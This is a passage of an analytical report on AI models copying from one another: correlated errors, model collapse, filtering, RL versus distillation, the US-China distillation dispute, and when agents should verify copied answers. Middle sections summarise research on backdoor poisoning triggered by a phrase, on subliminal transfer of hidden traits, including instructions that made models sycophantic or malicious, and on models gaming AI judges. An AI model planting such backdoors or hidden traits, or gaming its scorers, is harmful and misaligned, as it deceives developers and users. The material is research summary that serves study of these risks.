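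Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models, ranging from small ones to the strongest available in June 2026. Every model failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, about two and a half times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. No vote among the models could have solved those problems, because none of the answers was right.

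A common remedy is to have a model from a different family check the first one's answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than it seems. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

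Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of r = 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families with one method of reading the models' internal activity, the figure would be 9.8 percent. At 0.26, the average across families, it would be 8.2 percent. Reducing each model's error rate from 20 to 15 percent would help more than choosing models from different families, since both would then accept 6.8 percent of false claims even within a family.

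Their measurements showed at most a small benefit from mixing families. With the same method, two checkers from one family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for two checkers from different families. With a second method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. So a more accurate checker is usually a better choice than one that merely comes from another company.

### Several models instead of one

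These experiments compared models at a single point in time, but differences between models may matter more over several generations, when models train on one another's output. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) asked whether a lineage lasts longer if several models share the work.

The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies for the next round, and repeated this ten times. The total amount of text was the same in every group, so in the group of sixteen, each copy trained on only a sixteenth of it.

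At first the single model predicted real Wikipedia articles best, because it had been trained on the most text, but it got worse quickly. The sixteen models started out much worse and improved as they trained on one another's output. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and it was sixteen when each model was almost three times as large.

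Models that learned from different articles have different gaps, so one model's output can contain something another lacks. A single model trains only on text it could already have written. The sixteen models may also have been protected by training on less poor text each per round. Hodel and West accept this as part of the explanation, but their further tests found that the amount of data did not fully explain the difference. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original articles in every round reduced the difference between the groups, mainly by helping the single model.

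This is good evidence that several models can slow the loss of knowledge, at least when each has up to about 350 million weights. It doesn't show that they would stay accurate as the world changes. The articles never changed, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether their statements were true. If all sixteen models had learned the same outdated fact, exchanging text could not have corrected it.

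### Learning traits that the text doesn't mention

A student model can learn more than its teacher's outputs show, unlike a copier in the biological models, which can get only what its demonstrator shows. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before the training.

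*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a shift in the teacher's activations, the values a model computes while processing text. The instruction pushes the activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that started from the same weights can predict those numbers better if its own activations shift in the same direction, and that shift also makes it more likely to say that it loves cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, the effect almost disappeared.

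The averaging formula helps explain why having many examples gives no protection. The random part of the teacher's numbers differs from list to list and averages out over 10,000 lists. The slight shift affects every list, like the reporter's mistake about the concert, so averaging doesn't remove it. None of the lists is false, and a distortion rate would count them all as honest copies.

However, the effect is fragile. It usually requires the teacher and student to have started from the same model, because different models represent the same concept in different ways. Nief and colleagues found it when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the general instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a student named wolves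 in 50 percent of its answers when given the instructions used in its training and in 13 percent when given none, compared with 9 percent before training.

These results make subliminal learning look like a minor risk in ordinary training, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service adjusts the weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) also shows that a student can fail to acquire a trait even though the data contain it. Its method searches for the instruction that best explains a set of training data, and often recovered the teacher's favourite animal from numbers that had no effect on the student. Small changes to the training, such as adding 16 random tokens to the student's instructions, then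 made the student show the preference. A student that seems unaffected is therefore weak evidence that its training data contain no hidden trait.

A model can also pass on a tendency to unrelated models. Hu and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction and had it select examples from an existing collection. Each example paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the selecting model had written none of the answers. Training on the selected examples made four unrelated models more inclined to flatter users or, with a different hidden instruction, to behave maliciously.

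A trait can even pass from one model to another through scores alone. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge had written. Its preference shifted slightly towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 percent. Kim and Choi detected no effect with judges from another model family.

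*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a trait related to their teacher's instead of the same one. Testing a student only for its teacher's known traits could miss this.

### When a few corrupted documents matter

In the explore-or-copy model, a copier follows one random demonstrator, so halving γ, the rate of distortion, halves its chance of getting a distorted copy. A false document would therefore seem to do less harm in a larger corpus.

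Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found an exception in which the number of corrupted documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included a small number of documents teaching them to misbehave when a particular phrase appeared and to act normally otherwise. Roughly the same number of corrupted documents was enough to teach every model this behavior, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

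A likely reason is that the clean text contained nothing about the phrase. A language model learns what usually follows in a given context, so clean documents offset a corrupted one mainly when they are about the same thing. If the phrase appears only in corrupted documents, all the model's examples of it are corrupted, however small a share of the corpus those documents make up.

The same reasoning applies to obscure facts. Suppose a corpus contains ten million documents, of which 200 mention a rarely used function, and 120 of those 200 make the same false claim about it. The overall distortion rate is about 0.001 percent, but a model that gives the most common answer will repeat the false claim every time. Adding another ten million documents on other subjects halves the overall rate but doesn't change the answer.

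The experiments don't show that a fixed number of documents could change what a model believes about a well-known fact when thousands of other texts state it accurately. Souly and colleagues tested hidden responses to a phrase, not false beliefs, and their largest model was small compared with the strongest current ones. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of these responses, even though that text wasn't written to correct it.

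## What replaces survival and reproduction when AI systems learn?

In the biological models, survival removes agents with bad answers, so the answers that remain are more worth copying. It also determines who reproduces, and therefore how much the next generation copies and explores. For AI systems, developers take the place of survival by choosing which outputs to keep as training data and how much of the training is copying.

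### Which outputs get copied

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They keep text that looks typical, that people like, or that passes a test. Le treats these filters as copying strategies. Keeping typical text is like following the majority, keeping the highest-scoring text is like copying the most successful individuals, and testing each output and replacing the failures is critical social learning.

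Le tested the first kind on OPT-125m. Each generation produced twice as much text as was needed to train the next, and he kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations without fresh data, 5 percent of the rare words were left, compared with 57 percent when he kept a random half. The last model's writing was also more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

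A rare word makes a passage less likely, so this filter tends to discard passages that contain one, and the effect compounds over generations. If passages with a certain word get through half as often as others, the word's frequency halves in every generation and falls to about a thousandth of its original level after ten.

Le tried more filters on the simpler word-trigram models. The table shows the Darwin lineages after 12 generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so a larger increase is worse:

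| Text kept in each generation | Rare words left | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 percent | 7.7 |
| A random half | 20 percent | 7.7 |
| The half that its own model rated most likely | 24 percent | 7.9 |
| The half that a reference model of Darwin's text rated most likely | 2 percent | 11.2 |
| The half that best matched human word sequences | 3 percent | 107.5 |
| The half richest in rare words | 56 percent | 12.3 |

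The reference model had been trained on real sentences by Darwin, so that filter did use outside information. But the model had learned only what his sentences usually look like, and rare words are unusual by definition. Favouring rare words kept many of them, but also kept the errors around them.

Human preferences narrow a model's output in a similar way. In the usual mathematical description, a person looks at several outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to eʳ, where r measures how much people like it. If the person chooses from many outputs, an output with share p has this share of the next training set:

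p′ = p × eʳ / (average of eʳ)

This is the replicator equation with human preference in place of fitness. If two ways of answering a question start out equally common and people like one of them more by 0.1 on this scale, the preferred one makes up over 99 percent of the answers after 50 rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves the general result that a model retrained only on chosen outputs ends up maximising the expected reward, while the variation in reward disappears.

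Variety in a model's outputs can survive if people disagree about which ones are best. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that selection by several competing reward functions can lead to a stable mixture of outputs. But the order of selection matters. *The Alignment Game* (2025) simulates an owner who filters a model's training data before the public filters its output. When their preferences were entirely different, the model's outputs converged on whatever the public liked best within the range the owner had chosen.

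More human selection can backfire when models train on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this mathematically for two models, which could be an image generator and a caption writer. Selecting the first model's data more strictly also changes what the second learns, which then affects the first through the second's output. Under some conditions, the first model ends up further from its own users' preferences than it would with less selection. This cannot happen to a model that trains only on its own output.

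These filters differ in where their information comes from, which Le considers more important than how much they discard. A likelihood filter uses only text that already exists. A preference filter adds what people like, which is information about the world only if those people know the answer. Somebody who has run fillna() in pandas 3.0.0 would reject a description of its old behaviour, but somebody who hasn't may prefer that description because it is clearly written.

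A test that runs the code adds information about the world, but only about what the test covers. Suppose 30 percent of a model's programs are correct, and a test passes all of those plus a tenth of the wrong ones. Then 81 percent of the programs that pass are correct. Running the same test again doesn't raise that figure, because the remaining wrong programs pass every time. Le tested neither preference filters nor tests like this one, so the case for them depends on other researchers' work.

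### Exploring by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model explores by attempting a problem many times. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions and rewarded correct final answers, however the model reached them. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

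DeepSeek's method compares attempts at the same problem. If an attempt earns reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, A is about +1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. But if all eight fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 16 times in a row more than 98 percent of the time. A model that can hardly do the task yet therefore needs very many attempts to learn from this kind of exploration.

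It also takes more resources when the test is slow. An earlier version of the same paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long. Its final model, R1, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a math test. V3, which DeepSeek had built on the same base with less reinforcement learning on reasoning, scored 39.2 percent. On a software engineering test, R1 scored 49.2 percent and V3 scored 42.0 percent.

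For tasks such as writing, no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Another AI model can score the answers, but according to the paper, the model in training may then learn to earn high scores without doing the task well. DeepSeek limited training on these scores to a few hundred steps.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always explore the world as it is now, either. When a model trains on mathematics problems with an answer key, people have already found the answers, and the model only explores ways of reaching them. If a coding model practises on a machine with an old version of the pandas library, it will earn reward for using calls that no longer work in newer versions.

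The exploration also starts from what the base model has already learned. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), base models do as well as their reinforcement-trained versions, or better, when both get many attempts at each problem. If so, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose reliably among solutions it could already produce. DeepSeek partly agrees in its paper, crediting the base model's training text, which included many worked solutions, with supplying plausible candidates that reinforcement learning could pick from. Some of the web pages in that text contained answers by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. In such cases, the test selects among answers the model learned by copying.

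### When one model explores for another

DeepSeek then trained smaller "student" models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these students did better than the small models DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of the larger students beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning.

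A likely reason is that a small model solves too few hard problems to learn much from its own attempts, while a teacher's solution shows it what to write at every step. Copying also takes very little compute if someone else has already done the exploration. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a distilled model with 8 billion weights that scored 86 percent on AIME 2024, slightly more than a model with 235 billion weights that had used nearly 60,000 times as much training compute.

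That ratio overstates the advantage of copying. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model about 30 times larger would have needed 2,000 times as much text to produce that ratio. The comparison apparently counts only the final step and omits the teacher's training and the student's original training.

More recent results are mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also reports that distillation often beats direct reinforcement learning for small models. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that direct reinforcement learning beat distillation for Qwen2.5 base models with 500 million to 32 billion weights.

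The amount and difficulty of the teacher's material may explain some of this. In the second study, the smallest model gained nothing from two small sets of teacher solutions, one of them on 1,000 competition questions, and improved only with a harder set of questions. DeepSeek's students had 800,000 examples. Reinforcement learning had also improved, and the best 32-billion-weight model in the comparison used a newer method. So DeepSeek's result shows that simple copying can outperform reinforcement learning, but not that it usually does.

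Many developers now combine copying and exploring in on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher scores each token by whether it would have been more or less likely than the student to write it. The student learns from its own mistakes, as an explorer does, but the corrections come from another model rather than from the world. If the teacher has wrongly learned that fillna() still accepts "method", it will push the student away from correct code.

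This method can save a lot of computing. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that a version in which a model teaches itself matched reinforcement learning with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that smaller students of a 12-billion-weight teacher came close to models that had each gone through reinforcement learning, but did not consistently match them.

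### Who decides how much to explore?

In Rogers' model, copying spreads too far because explorers get no share of what copiers gain from them. A company that owns both the explorer and the copier doesn't have this problem. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for reading documents in which several teachers with 4 billion weights each learned one type of material, partly by reinforcement learning. One student with 800 million weights then copied from all of them. The developer paid for the exploration once and kept the whole gain. According to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training a student from several teachers in this way has become common.

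DeepSeek alternated between copying and exploring to make R1 itself. The stages show why a developer might want both:

| Latest stage of training | Following instructions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| A fresh start, imitating a few thousand example conversations | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Imitating selected model answers and other text | 78.1 | 78.1 |
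| A final round of reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 79.8 |

Imitating the conversations made the model much better at following instructions than R1-Zero but worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. A developer who sees such scores can correct the mix within one project, whereas a biological population adjusts only as more successful agents leave more offspring or imitators. But if the tests don't cover rare or recently changed facts, a mix that loses them will look just as good.

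The outcome also depends on how agents change their behaviour. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, compare models in which players imitate successful neighbours with models in which they learn from their own rewards. They point out that people can usually see what others do, but not what rewards they get. Similarly, an AI company can use a competitor's product without seeing which part of its training made it successful.

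Changing the rule can reverse a prediction. Under the replicator equation, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dies out. Zheng and colleagues describe simulations in which two players who learned from their own rewards came to cooperate, provided they gave enough weight to past experience and future payoffs. A company that plans several AI models ahead may therefore explore where evolutionary game theory predicts it would copy.

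### The dispute over distillation

When the explorer and the copier belong to different companies, the conflict between producers and scroungers can return, because copying can reduce the explorer's earnings. In Rogers' model, copiers take nothing from explorers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement costs 100 million dollars to find and 10 million to copy. The company that finds it earns 20 million a month until a competitor has copied it, after which each earns 5 million a month. If copying takes six months, the explorer makes a 50 million profit in the first year and the copier makes 20 million. If copying takes three months, the explorer makes 5 million and the copier 35 million. If it takes less than about 2.7 months, the explorer loses money in the first year.

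In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying in a way that harms American developers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these six Chinese companies' development and alleges that they hid behind intermediaries to get around the American companies' terms of use. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained from other models.

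China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation itself is legal and common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mostly about how the Chinese companies got access and what they used it for.

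The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who says Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is appealing because one expensive query to an American model can provide an example that a Chinese team uses many times.

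*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives figures for both the copying and the performance gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to about 9 in November 2025.

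The company that came closest to the Americans in that period thus has the fewest reported exchanges, and 150,000 is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own small student models. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause, but it is weak because the counts come only from Anthropic, cover only Claude and refer to different periods. SCSP concludes that benchmark scores cannot be used to distinguish gains due to distillation from China's own progress.

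Some details in the agencies' case are doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks this is unlikely because Fable 5 came out too late.

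Lambert's main argument is that developers mostly use a stronger model's answers early in training, to get a new model started on a type of task, and then do a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning of their own. Distillation matters less to the final result as the contribution of reinforcement learning grows. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a very good start for reasoning but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

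However, the arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows that a good start can help a lot when a model rarely solves a problem by itself. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant" and ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. That would be a more direct test than benchmark scores, because companies that mainly copy would soon slow down too, while companies that explore would catch up and overtake. Cutting off access to American models would be another test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would cause only a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies, since large technology firms have plenty of their own data.

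Competition recreates part of the producer and scrounger game, but the roles are not fixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, to companies with a lot of computing power. Yet DeepSeek both copied and explored, then published R1 for others to copy. According to AsiaOne, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who had trained a Chinese model on OpenAI's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

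American companies can also make copying less attractive in a way that Rogers' explorers cannot. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise the companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. In the explore-or-copy model, this raises γ, the probability that a demonstrator distorts. A copier that cannot tell altered answers from honest ones would then have more reason to explore. The agencies say that Chinese companies already evaluate the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. If a company wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would also get altered answers, and would probably have no such system for detecting them.

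### A small number of model families

The replicator equation and many of the results about copying describe very large populations, but there are few advanced AI models on the market. The agencies' advisory traces the copying by all six Chinese companies to four American model families: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

American companies also copy from Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on open Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. The agencies say that Moonshot had trained an earlier version, Kimi K2, on data from GPT-4o. If so, an error in GPT-4o could have reached Inkling through two rounds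 of copying, and a user who compared the three models would see the same error from three companies.

With so few families, chance matters more. Suppose each family has a 20 percent chance of knowing a rare fact, independently of the others. With 100 families, at least one almost certainly knows it. With ten, the chance that none does is 11 percent, and with four it is 41 percent. The real chance is higher because the families share training data and so tend to have the same gaps. The earlier result that a population which only copies eventually loses its best answers therefore applies especially to AI models. However, a company can restore a lost answer from old weights or training data if the answer is still true.

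A small population also changes the incentive to explore. In the example of Rogers' model with u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, copying spreads until 12 percent of the population explores, which would be about half a developer out of four. If one of the four explores, it gets 0.70 per generation while the copiers get 0.83. If it switched to copying, nobody would find new answers and everyone's existing answers would go out of date. It would get more than 0.70 for four generations and less from the fifth onwards. In a very large population, one agent's switch would have no noticeable effect on what it could copy later. A single large developer may therefore have a good reason to keep exploring even while others copy from it, but only if it looks far enough ahead.

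## When should an AI agent check a copied answer against the world?

Critical social learning, in which an agent copies an answer, checks it, and explores only if it fails, did well in the earlier models partly because checks used no resources. Real checks take time, computing power or money, so an agent needs to know when one is worth doing.

### The rule for one agent

As in Rogers' model, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and exploring always finds the right answer at a cost of c. A copied answer is right with probability a, and checking it costs c_v. If checks never make mistakes, the agent has these options:

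| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Copy without checking | a |
| Explore | 1 − c |
| Copy, check, and explore if the copy fails | 1 − c_v − (1 − a)c |

The last payoff comes from Le. The agent always ends up with the right answer and always pays for the check, but pays for exploring only when the copy is wrong. Checking beats copying without a check if

c_v < (1 − a)(1 − c)

because a check helps only when the copy is wrong, and it then replaces a worthless answer with one worth 1 − c. Checking beats exploring if

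c_v < ac

because a right copy saves the agent the cost of exploring.

At c = 0.3 and c_v = 0.05, checking is the best option when a, the share of copied answers that are right, is between 0.17 and 0.93. If 90 percent are right, checking yields a payoff of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for copying without checking. If 95 percent are right, checking yields 0.935 and copying without checking yields 0.95, so the agent should skip the check. If fewer than 17 percent are right, the agent should ignore the copied answer and explore.

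Both conditions can hold only if c_v is below c(1 − c), which is 0.21 in this example and never more than 0.25. Checking is therefore never the best option when its cost, c_v, is more than a quarter of the value of the right answer, no matter how doubtful the copy is.

The rule also shows when to recheck a stored answer. If an answer was true when the agent stored it and the world changes with probability u per period, it is still true after t periods with probability (1 − u)^t. At the same costs, checking becomes worthwhile after 2 periods if u is 0.05, 8 if u is 0.01, and 75 if u is 0.001.

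In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) found a rule of the same form for agents with two kinds of check. The first gives each answer a score, and the second takes more resources but settles whether the answer is right. The best policy accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and uses the second check on those in between. Their proof assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 80 percent of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. The scores also need to vary, because a first check that gave every answer the same average score would be calibrated but wouldn't help the agent choose which answers to check further.

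### When a wrong answer does harm

A wrong answer can be worse than none. If it costs the agent H, checking beats bare copying when

c_v < (1 − a)(1 + H − c)

If a source is right 99 percent of the time, checking its answer is worth 0.007 when a wrong answer does no harm and 0.107 when the harm is ten times the value of a right answer.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. No score based on the memory alone can distinguish the two cases.

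They also show that a check is worthless if it cannot change what the agent does. Suppose the address has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a check is correct 90 percent of the time. The chance that the address is wrong rises to 32 percent if it fails the check and falls to 0.6 percent if it passes. If a wrong delivery is less than about three times as bad as not delivering, the agent should send the parcel even if the address fails. If a wrong delivery is more than 172 times as bad, the agent should not send the parcel even if the address passes. In either case, it should skip the check.

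Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a program that decides which facts to check before an agent acts. In tests with simulated tools, agents that never checked did harm in 69 percent of runs. Checking everything reduced this to 28 percent, and selective checking reduced it to 7 percent with about two-fifths less spending on checks. Selective checking did better partly because it let through fewer proposed actions, 44 percent compared with 63 percent when agents checked everything. The researchers deliberately made stored facts outdated or checks unreliable in many tests, so harm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

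### Checks that make mistakes

Le assumes that checks are always right. The following extension to unreliable checks is not Le's and does not come from any published model. Suppose a check catches a share d of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share r of right ones, and the agent explores after every rejection. Its average payoff is

a(1 − rc) + (1 − a)d(1 − c) − c_v

A right copy is worth 1, minus the cost of exploring if the check rejects it. A wrong copy is worth 1 − c if the check catches it and nothing otherwise. Checking now beats bare copying if

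c_v < (1 − a)d(1 − c) − arc

The last term is the loss from exploring after a false alarm. It grows with a, so false alarms matter most when the source is good.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how often programs that language models write to check solutions accept wrong solutions and reject right ones. They gave 222 tasks to 19 models and ran the resulting programs on 4,993 right and wrong solutions that the models had not seen. Every model's programs were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The best programs, from GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6 percent of wrong solutions but also 32.6 percent of right ones.

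Language models can also judge answers directly. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a test in which a language model compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. It missed 33.6 percent of the errors and rejected 16.2 percent of the right answers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B missed 14 percent of errors and raised false alarms on 14 percent of sound proofs when it combined several prompts. The table shows when each kind of check would pay at c = 0.3 and c_v = 0.05:

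| Check | Errors caught (d) | Right answers rejected (r) | Checking is best when a is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 percent | 0 percent | 0.17 and 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judging proofs | 86 percent | 14 percent | 0.42 and 0.86 |
| Program written by GPT-6-astra | 95 percent | 33 percent | 0.37 and 0.81 |
| Language model comparing mathematics answers | 66 percent | 16 percent | 0.59 and 0.81 |

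If the source is right 90 percent of the time, the GPT-6-astra program would lower the agent's payoff even if it were free, because the agent would lose more from false alarms than it would gain from caught errors.

Much of this problem looks fixable. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine-tenths of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. One such program banned a harmless database query that valid solutions used, and the model that wrote it had never confirmed that any complete solution would pass. An agent can find many of these faults by testing its check on an answer it already knows is right.

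The share of errors caught also depends on who made them. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5 percent of a sample of software problems, a persistent attacker found a wrong program that passed the tests. A deceptive demonstrator could likewise search for a false answer that passes the check. An agent copying from a source it distrusts should therefore not rely on a value of d measured on honest mistakes.

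### What a population settles on

The accuracy of a copied source partly depends on how many people check it. In Le's version of Rogers' model, people can ask an AI model, and its next release learns from what they write. People who check its answers end up with the right answer and write it down, so they supply fresh data as explorers do.

Le's Proposition 2 describes what happens when explorers, copiers and checkers compete. If c_v is less than c(1 − c), the explorers disappear, and the model's accuracy settles at

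a = 1 − c_v / (1 − c)

as long as checkers can supply enough fresh data to sustain it. The average payoff is equal to that accuracy. At c = 0.3 and c_v = 0.05, both are 0.929, compared with 0.70 when nobody checks. This is the accuracy at which one agent is indifferent between checking and bare copying.

The equilibrium is stable because when more people check, the model becomes more accurate, which makes checking less worthwhile. Le's calculations gave the same result from four different starting mixtures.

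The condition c_v < c(1 − c) also follows from the individual rule. In Rogers' paradox, copied answers are right with probability 1 − c, so a check is worth c(1 − c). If c_v is higher than that, checkers do no better than everyone else, and the paradox returns.

The model's own output can limit its accuracy. If the model generates 60 percent of its own training text and the world changes with probability 0.05 per generation, Le's formula gives an accuracy of only 0.88 even when every agent checks. Every agent then keeps checking and gets a payoff of 0.915.

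### The unpaid benefit of checking

Like explorers, people who check get no share of what later copiers gain, so too few of them check. Le's equations show how much this matters. The table assumes that c = 0.3, u = 0.05, copying is perfect, and people write all the training text:

| Cost of a check (c_v) | Share who check at equilibrium | Average payoff | Share that would be best for everyone | Average payoff |
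|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68 percent | 0.929 | 99 percent | 0.935 |
| 0.10 | 32 percent | 0.857 | 69 percent | 0.894 |
| 0.15 | 19 percent | 0.786 | 55 percent | 0.864 |
| 0.20 | 13 percent | 0.714 | 47 percent | 0.838 |

The shortfall hardly matters when the cost of a check is very low, but at a cost of 0.20 it removes most of what checking could add to the 0.70 that explorers earn. Lowering the cost also helps more than persuading people to check more. Reducing it from 0.15 to 0.05 raises the average payoff to 0.929 without any persuasion, while getting the ideal share of people to check at 0.15 raises it only to 0.864.

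The same thing happens in a chain of agents that each build on the last one's output. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for the long-run share of wrong outputs. If each agent introduces an error with probability g and catches a share d of the errors it inherits, that share is

g / (g + d − gd)

With g = 0.05, nearly every output is eventually wrong if nobody checks. Catching half of the inherited errors keeps the share of wrong outputs at 9.5 percent, and catching all of them lowers it only to 5 percent. An agent that considers just its own output would underestimate the value of a check, because an error it misses also reaches the agents after it.

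A reward for checking can help but can also mislead people. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, study agents who each receive a private clue about whether a machine design is faulty, then decide in turn whether to replace their machines. A test can prove that a fault exists but can also miss one. An agent who would replace the machine regardless of the result has no reason to pay for a test, even though later agents would learn from it. A bounty for finding faults gives that agent a reason to test.

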